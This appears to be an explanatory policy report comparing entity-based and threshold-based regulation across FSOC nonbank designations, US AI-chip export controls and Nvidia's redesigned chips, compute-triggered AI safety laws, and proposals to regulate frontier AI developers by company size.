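The United States tried to solve the problem by letting regulators add individual firms to the regulatory perimeter. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and most of its other voting members head federal financial agencies.

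The law gave the council an entity-based power and an activity-based one, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Case Against Activity-Based Financial Regulation* (2017) explains. The council can designate a non-bank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve, which then sets capital, liquidity and other standards for it. It can also recommend stricter rules for an activity, but other agencies can ignore the recommendation. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* found that the council had used this second power only once, to press for money market fund reform in 2012.

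To designate a company, the council must find that the company's distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten American financial stability. At least 85% of the company's revenue or assets must be financial. Two thirds of the council's voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary, who therefore has a veto.

The council designated four companies, and all four lost the label within about five years:

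| Company | Main business | Designated | Label ended | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | Lending | 2013 | 2016 | It sold most of its business |
| AIG | Insurance | 2013 | 2017 | It had shrunk, and the council reassessed the risk |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | 2013 | 2018 | The council reassessed the risk |
| MetLife | Insurance | 2014 | 2016 | It won in court |

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, had relied heavily on commercial paper and needed government guarantees for its debt in 2008. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time the council removed the label in June 2016, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and depended much less on short-term debt.

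The company's economic substance changed, so this was not regulatory arbitrage. It resembled a 2009 proposal by Goodhart and his co-authors to let firms leave supervision by shrinking. The label was only one reason for the sales, since many investors wanted General Electric to concentrate on industry.

Wells Fargo, a bank, bought several of the lending businesses that GE Capital sold, which brought them under bank regulation. A Canadian pension investor bought Antares, which lent to companies owned by private equity firms and is now a large private credit manager. The sales made a failure of GE Capital less dangerous, but some of its former lending stayed outside the banks.

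Prudential had not shrunk when it lost its SIFI designation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018) points out that Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, preferred an activity-based approach and could veto any new designation. A company could thus lose its designation by changing its business or by waiting for the council's leadership to change.

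### MetLife goes to court

MetLife, a large life insurer, learned in July 2013 that the council was considering it for designation. Over the next year its representatives met the council's staff 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. In December 2014 the council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, and the company sued.

Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation in March 2016. She ruled in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that MetLife was eligible for designation, but that the council had acted arbitrarily in three ways:

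- Its own 2012 guidance had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. It did not do so for MetLife, and it denied having changed its approach.
- The guidance had defined a threat as something severe enough to do significant damage to the economy. The council added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife but never estimated their losses. It also refused to deduct $48.7 billion for collateral.
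- It refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that had faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring costs.

The council answered that creditors protected by collateral would sell it in a crisis, which would push down prices and hurt other investors. Collyer replied that the council had not estimated that damage either.

Her ruling on costs was harder to satisfy. Nobody could calculate the exact cost of the standards for designated insurers because the Federal Reserve had not yet written them. But MetLife had argued that they could cost billions of dollars and weaken the company, and the council had no response.

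The ruling concerned the council's reasoning and did not establish that MetLife was safe. The government appealed, but the two sides agreed to drop the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided the question.

The process took 17 months from notice to designation, and the lawsuit took another 15. Any company with enough money for lawyers can impose similar delays. A rule for a whole class of firms can also end up in court, but a company that regulators single out has more reason to fight because its competitors do not bear the same cost. Even before the ruling, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its American retail business, citing the risk of higher capital requirements as one reason.

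Some critics of designation feared that investors would treat it as a promise of rescue and lend to designated companies more cheaply. The companies' efforts to escape it suggest that, for them, the burden outweighed any such benefit.

### Activities first, then firms, then activities again

In December 2019 the council adopted guidance under which it would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity, and would consider designating a company only if that failed. It would also weigh the costs and benefits of designation and assess how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. The council dropped all three commitments in its November 2023 *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations*.

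On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The proposal, published on GovInfo, would also raise the bar for designation. A threat would have to be one that could do "severe damage" to the economy, rather than one that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for it. Before designating a company, the council would tell it or its regulators how to reduce the risk, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days.

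The council argues that activity-based rules treat competitors equally and give business less reason to move to lightly regulated firms. Its advance notice would also fix a weakness of the old system, in which a company might not know what it had to change. But the council concedes that starting with activities and analysing costs could delay action against a dangerous company. Bear Stearns used up most of its cash in four days. The council could still use its emergency powers, but by then a company would have little time to raise capital.

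The cost-benefit test depends heavily on how much designation would reduce a company's chance of failure, which is hard to measure. Suppose the failure would cost the economy $200 billion and designation would cost $300 million a year. If designation cuts the annual chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.3%, it saves an average of $400 million a year and passes the test. If it cuts the chance from 0.2% to 0.12%, it saves an average of only $160 million a year and fails the test.

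Markets may not help much with the estimate. AIG still had a high credit rating at the start of September 2008. The 2026 proposal partly addresses this by having the council assume a weak economy and stress across the financial industry when it assesses a company. The council also would not have to find that failure is likely.

Activity-based regulation is especially difficult in the United States because several agencies may share responsibility for one activity. The Federal Reserve sees a bank's repo lending to a hedge fund, for example, while the SEC oversees the fund's adviser. The economist Gustavo Pessoa argues in *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance* that regulators should start by collecting and sharing data on such links and extending stress tests beyond banks. He would not regulate every fund like a bank. Shared data would help regulators see where risk is building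 up, but they would still need the power to act.

The council has not designated a company since MetLife. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for review. Other committees kept monitoring risks, and member agencies told the auditors that the system worked. But private credit grew rapidly over those years. The 2023 guidance made designation easier for the last eight months of that period, though this alone was evidently not enough to get the council to designate companies again.

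The council was still working on the new guidance in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the council voted on its budget and minutes on 29 September, but does not mention a vote on the guidance.

### Why detailed rules lag behind finance

Rules for firms and rules for activities can both go out of date. In *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, Awrey and Judge (2020) argue that rule-making procedures assume a stable system that regulators understand, while finance is complex and keeps changing. Firms also adapt to the rules, as in Kane's regulatory dialectic. By the time regulators have studied a market, proposed a rule and answered comments, that market may no longer exist.

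Regulators often respond with more detailed rules. The British rulebook for banks grew from about 400,000 words in 2007 to more than 720,000 in 2017. The Dodd-Frank Act required 11 federal agencies to write 243 sets of new rules and conduct 67 studies. Awrey and Judge believe many of the reforms made finance safer, but they think regulators spend too much effort perfecting rules in advance and too little checking how those rules work in practice.

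Money market fund reform supports this argument. The SEC took until 2023 to remove the trigger that had worsened the run of March 2020.

Other explanations also fit the history. Awrey and Judge discuss the views that legislators write poor rules in a hurry after a crisis, that financial firms lobby for rules that suit them, and that public pressure for regulation fades. They consider these accounts incomplete, partly because technical bodies rather than Congress designed many of the most disputed reforms.

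The MetLife case shows how hard it is to set the right standard of proof. The council could not know exactly how losses would spread from a failing insurer, so requiring precise estimates could block almost any designation. But if the council did not have to estimate losses at all, it could designate a large company on little more than suspicion.

Awrey and Judge discuss more experiments and automatic expiry dates for rules, which would force regulators to look at the evidence again. The risk with expiry dates is that a capital rule could come up for renewal late in a boom, when banks are reporting few losses and the last crisis seems a long time ago.

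## Chip export limits and the processors designed to meet them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most capable AI chips to China. The stated aim is to keep China from using them for weapons, military planning and surveillance. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, defined the restricted chips by their technical specifications. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded by designing chips that fell just short of the limits.

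### The A800 and H800

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip was restricted only if it reached both of these limits:

- **Processing performance of 4,800.** This is the number of trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.
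- **A transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips.** Developers train large models on many chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange results.

The bureau would normally refuse a licence for a restricted chip. China had provided roughly 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the company had good reason to stay below the limits. It introduced the A800 within about a month and the H800 in March 2023. Nvidia's specifications give these figures:

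| Chip | Processing performance | Transfer rate, GB per second | Restricted in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

Nvidia lowered the transfer rate but did not change the processing performance. The H800 was also much slower at high-precision arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

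Suppose a step in training a model takes an H100 system 90 seconds of calculation and 10 seconds of data exchange. At the H800's transfer rate, the exchange takes 22.5 seconds, so the step takes 112.5 seconds instead of 100. Good software can avoid some of the delay by calculating and exchanging data at the same time. The buyer therefore got most of what the rule was meant to withhold, so these two chips are a close parallel to regulatory arbitrage in finance.

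### Performance density and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau dropped the transfer rate as a test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

A limit on processing performance alone would have left another way to avoid the rules. A designer could split a chip with a score of 8,000 into two chips that score 4,000 each, and customers could buy twice as many. The bureau therefore added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Splitting a chip does not lower its density. If the original measures 800 square millimetres and each half measures 400, all three chips have a density of 10.

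The new rule had three tiers. Export Compliance Daily gives the ranges for the middle one:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the bureau first |
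| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the bureau first |
| Anything lower | | No licence under this test |

After a notification, the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The score was just over 1% below the 2,400 limit, and the density was too low for the other middle range, so Nvidia did not even have to notify the bureau.

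This redesign hurt buyers far more than the previous one. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so the 90 seconds of calculation in the training example would take about 600. Buyers would need almost seven H20s to do the arithmetic of one H100, plus the electricity and networking to run them.

But the H20 was good at running finished models. To generate each piece of text, a chip reads much of the model from its memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. Reading all of a 70-gigabyte model takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 20.9 on the H100. The H100 performs better when serving many users at once. The 2023 rule didn't limit memory speed, so a chip that was weak at training could still be valuable.

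### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or transfer speed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that three months later the administration assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. Chinese authorities then discouraged local companies from buying the H20.

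In January 2026 the bureau went further and agreed to consider exports of the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case. The rule, published on GovInfo, allows this review for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit, and has a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

Under the rule, an exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and it must show that these sales won't delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must check samples from every shipment, so a manufacturer's own specifications are no longer enough. H200s bound for China passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

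Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that in July an American official told Congress only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. China was also licensing imports, and the first deliveries under its licences came in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The American licences reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

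Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in its next reported quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company made this decision itself. In early December 2026, American rules still allowed H200 exports case by case, but Nvidia was not making them.

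### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company does not have to own a chip to use it. It can rent computing power from a data centre in another country and send its data over the internet. The export rules reached this arrangement last:

| How the company gets the computing power | From October 2022 | From late 2023 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys restricted chips for use in China | Licence | Licence | Licence |
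| Buys them through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore | Generally no licence | Licence | Licence |
| Rents them from a foreign data-centre owner | Generally no licence | Generally no licence | Licence above a threshold |

The 2023 rule covered foreign subsidiaries by basing restrictions on where a buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on the risks of rented computing but did not restrict it.

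Renting chips abroad gives a company much the same computing power and changes only who owns the chips and where they are. The export controls made foreign rental more attractive, but they did not create the business. Companies also rent to avoid the cost of building a data centre, and a Chinese company with customers in South-East Asia may want computers near those customers.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026 and finally restricted rentals of computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will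 provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts providing such a service after receiving the chips also needs a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Otherwise an operator could put 700 H100s in each of three linked buildings and stay below the threshold.

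A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the three groups of chips would have to exchange results over slow connections. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each group could serve different users. The threshold is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more than everyday use.

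The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media. The same chips can train other models, so a data centre that relies on the exemption will have to check how its customer uses them. Operators that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau makes contestable claims about the legality of some earlier rentals.

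To reduce illegal diversion, the bureau now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American companies that meet reporting conditions.

### The Entity List and its affiliates

The bureau also restricts sales to specific companies, which it names on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send these companies controlled goods, and often any American goods. In October 2023, the bureau added 13 entities to the list, made up of two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries. The list is an entity-based rule, like the designation of financial firms, while the performance limits apply to a chip regardless of who makes it.

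Until September 2025, the list covered only the legal entities it named. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under another name, and an exporter could usually supply it unless there were signs that the goods would go to the parent. The bureau then extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owns 30% of a business and another owns 25%, the business is covered. If the second cuts its stake to 15%, the total falls to 45% and the business is no longer automatically covered, though exporters must treat a large minority stake as a warning sign.

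The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year that November. The bureau has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the United States and China. The gap for unlisted subsidiaries, which the rule was written to narrow, thus remains open for diplomatic reasons.

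### What the controls achieved

The best-known evidence against the controls is DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that competed with leading American models but was trained on a lawful redesigned chip, the H800. Its technical report, published in December 2024, describes training on 2,048 H800s. The main run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the effect of the H800's lower transfer rate by writing software that overlapped calculation with data exchange.

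This is strong evidence that the 2022 limit was badly drawn, but weaker evidence against the 2023 revision, because the training run could have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s if arithmetic speed was the main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, and he had little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy.

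Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market harmed the American technology industry. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress had relayed a similar warning that Chinese and other foreign products would fill the gap. James reports that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026, which supports that prediction. But Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency in chips since well before 2022, and it limited H200 imports even after Washington allowed them. American controls probably sped up the shift to domestic chips without being its only cause.

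Chinese manufacturers could not replace Nvidia immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Separate controls on chip-making equipment helped keep that number down. Together with the limits on finished chips, they seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, especially after 2023. It is much harder to measure how much they slowed Chinese AI, because shortages also gave developers a reason to find more efficient methods.

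An export limit restricts who can buy computing power, but even a successful one does not require anyone to test a model or report an accident. An American developer can still buy as many H100s as it can afford. A sales limit can partly work even when a company designs a product just below it, because the buyer of an H20 gets a slower chip for training. By contrast, if a law requires safety tests above a certain amount of training compute, a developer that stays just below the threshold avoids the tests, and its model may be almost as dangerous as one that must be tested.

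## AI laws triggered by training compute

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois impose legal duties based on an AI model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The three states use 10²⁶, ten times as many.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of that speed, a developer with 50,000 H100s would cross the EU's threshold in about six days and the states' in about 58. On the same assumption, DeepSeek-V3's main training run took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds.

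### Why lawmakers chose compute

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to notify the government of training runs above that size and share the results of safety tests. No model on the market had yet used that much compute, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

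*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for using training compute as a legal trigger. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and research on "scaling laws" had linked greater compute to lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower loss could usually do more, including more harm.

Some other measures, such as a model's abilities and its number of users, track danger better than training compute, but nobody can test abilities before the model exists or count users before its release. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can check the total without learning trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

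Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to get around, because a developer that uses less compute generally ends up with a weaker model. This is true for a given training method, but it may not hold for a developer that finds a better one.

### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold | Main duties for models above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, but the developer can contest the result | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
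| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 |

Under the EU's law, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The state laws have no such procedure.

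The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls a model above the threshold a "frontier model". The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. It also makes large developers register with a new state office and pay a share of the office's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer.

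Moving to another state does little to help a developer avoid these laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. To avoid them by relocating, a developer would have to give up its users in those states, whereas a bank in the 1960s could keep its depositor and book the deposit in London.

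The duties to publish reports and disclose incidents apply to each model separately. If a company trains one model with more than 10²⁶ operations and five with fewer, California requires incident reports only for the first. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

### What counts towards the total

Suppose a developer uses computing power on one model as follows:

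| Use | Operations | State laws | EU AI Act, Recital 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7 × 10²⁵ | Count it | Counts it |
| Later training, such as reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ | Count it | Counts it |
| Generating synthetic training data with another model | 2 × 10²⁵ | Do not mention it | Counts it |
| Failed runs | 3 × 10²⁵ | Do not mention them | Does not mention them |
| Answering users after release | 20 × 10²⁵ | Do not mention it | Stops at release |

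The model is far above the EU's threshold however the developer counts the compute. Under the state laws, the first two rows come to 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold, and adding the synthetic data brings the total above it, to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The state laws count the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so a developer could reasonably argue that they don't count the compute used to make synthetic data.

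Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the original training run. They reported that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%, and that it was hard to track because outside companies often did it repeatedly. But they also cited estimates that improvements after the original run could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the states' decision to include it looks right.

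Because later training counts toward the threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for a model that two companies train in turn. If one company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 5 × 10²⁵, the finished model is above the threshold. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to exceed the threshold. A court could count only each company's own share, in which case neither would owe any duties, or it could attribute the whole total to the second company.

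Leaving out failed runs makes sense if nothing from them ends up in the model, because they add to the developer's bill but not to the model's abilities. Leaving out the computing used to produce answers is harder to justify, because many recent models work through a problem at length before they reply, and a smaller model that does this for longer can match a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation argues that training compute is a poor measure of such models.

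A developer could in principle train a model less and let it reason longer, but this would be expensive for a popular product. If longer reasoning raises the computation per answer from 10¹⁵ operations to 10¹⁶, a billion answers a day require an extra 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 10²⁶ over 11 days. For someone planning one cyberattack, though, the extra computing would cost almost nothing, so a model below the threshold could still be dangerous even if only a few people used it.

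Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, leaves a wider gap in these laws because the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments removed this provision, along with a requirement that the compute cost exceed $100 million. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to distil models, since small ones are cheaper to run, and under the amendments they can also avoid legal duties by doing so.

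### Too many models and too few

xAI released the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3, in February 2025. Crowell & Moring put the number at only a handful in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It says the true numbers would probably be higher, because developers publish less about models well behind the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

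A threshold meant for a few exceptional systems could therefore cover hundreds of ordinary ones. The Center for Data Innovation calls this a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Complying costs a small developer little in California, where its report on a new model need only cover basics such as release date, languages and intended uses. The testing and risk assessment that the EU requires cost more.

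The opposite error became much clearer on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article's statement that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes later training, which the state laws also count.

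Anthropic's strongest models may still be above the 10²⁶ threshold. A commenter on that post guessed that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it, and that several earlier Opus models were not. Anthropic has not published figures for each model. Even a model well below 10²⁶ could exceed the EU's threshold, so the disclosure damages the state laws more than the EU's.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute too, projections of how many models exceed the thresholds are too high. McCandlish added that relying only on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

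### How better methods erode a threshold

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a common scale for comparing models that had taken different tests. They estimated that developers needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations soon costs much less:

| Years later | Compute needed | State threshold | EU threshold |
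|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | At it | Above |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would keep models with that capability covered for about 15 months longer.

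Efficiency may already be improving more than sixfold a year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that a measure of loss in OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of this, so efficiency is not necessarily improving seven times faster. But if it improved twelvefold a year rather than sixfold, the lower threshold would gain only 11 months.

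A fixed compute threshold can increasingly cover models that don't need regulation while missing others that do. More models cross it as developers spend more on computing, but better methods can also keep models with the capabilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 below it. Raising the threshold would cover fewer models unnecessarily but miss more of those capable models.

### Cheaper training and deliberate avoidance

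Regulatory arbitrage would mean stopping a training run early, splitting it between companies or changing how the developer counts its compute, in order to avoid the law's duties. More efficient training methods can also bring models below the compute threshold, with a similar effect on what the law covers. Adopting them is not arbitrage, because they save the developer money whether or not a law mentions compute.

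Anthropic's disclosure is evidence of drift. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The company also proposed a threshold that would cover more of its own models and that, by his account, might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic would have had little reason to propose this if it had kept its models small to escape regulation.

Large developers also seem to have only a modest incentive to avoid the state laws. A developer that has trained one frontier model already needs a published safety plan, so keeping its next model below the threshold avoids only the duties specific to that model. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. To stay below the threshold, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would have to give up training it had planned to spend about $28 million on.

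A developer planning a training run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations would have to cut only about 1% to stay below the threshold, and its model would be almost as good. If developers were avoiding the law this way, their training runs should cluster just below 10²⁶, much as Nvidia's H20 chip came in just over 1% below an export limit. But AI companies usually keep their compute totals secret, and California does not require model reports to include them. Developers below the threshold do not have to publish a report. Outsiders therefore cannot check for this clustering, and regulators would struggle to.

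### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but defend it as an initial filter for identifying which models regulators should examine. They argue that tests of those models' capabilities should then determine what precautions developers must take. The state laws partly follow this design. They use compute to determine which models are covered, then require large developers to define dangerous capabilities and check for them.

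Treating the compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some paperwork and testing. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which the law never requires anyone to test. It is therefore better to set the threshold too low than too high, which is a reason to prefer the EU's combination of a low threshold and a right of rebuttal.

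Incident reporting doesn't need a compute filter. The filter helps regulators guess which models might cause harm, but an incident has already happened, and its seriousness is a better reason to report it than the model's training compute.

Capability tests could also replace compute as the trigger. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But a developer can run such tests only after some training, and by then it may already be using the model internally. The developer would also have a reason to make the model do badly on the tests.

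Developers can measure loss earlier than they can run most capability tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which adds many of a model's practical skills. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so a law would need a common test text that developers had not trained on.

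The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model as capable as those above it. This resembles the American council's power to designate a non-bank financial company, and could lead to similar disputes over evidence.

California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, which are the main strengths of a compute threshold. The department can only recommend a change, and the Legislature would have to pass it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would offset about 15 months of improvement, but only about three months of that would remain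 if legislators took a year to make the change.

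## AI laws triggered by the developer's size or identity

Lawmakers can also decide whom to regulate based on the company rather than its models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what these companies would have to do. Requirements could range from publishing safety information to accepting inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

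### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute had already become a poor guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

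Rules about the properties of individual models miss dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, a developer might have a very capable AI agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but someone could use them together. A spy might also steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

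A company-wide rule also avoids the problem of deciding what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how big a change triggers a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in anything they are training, storing or running.

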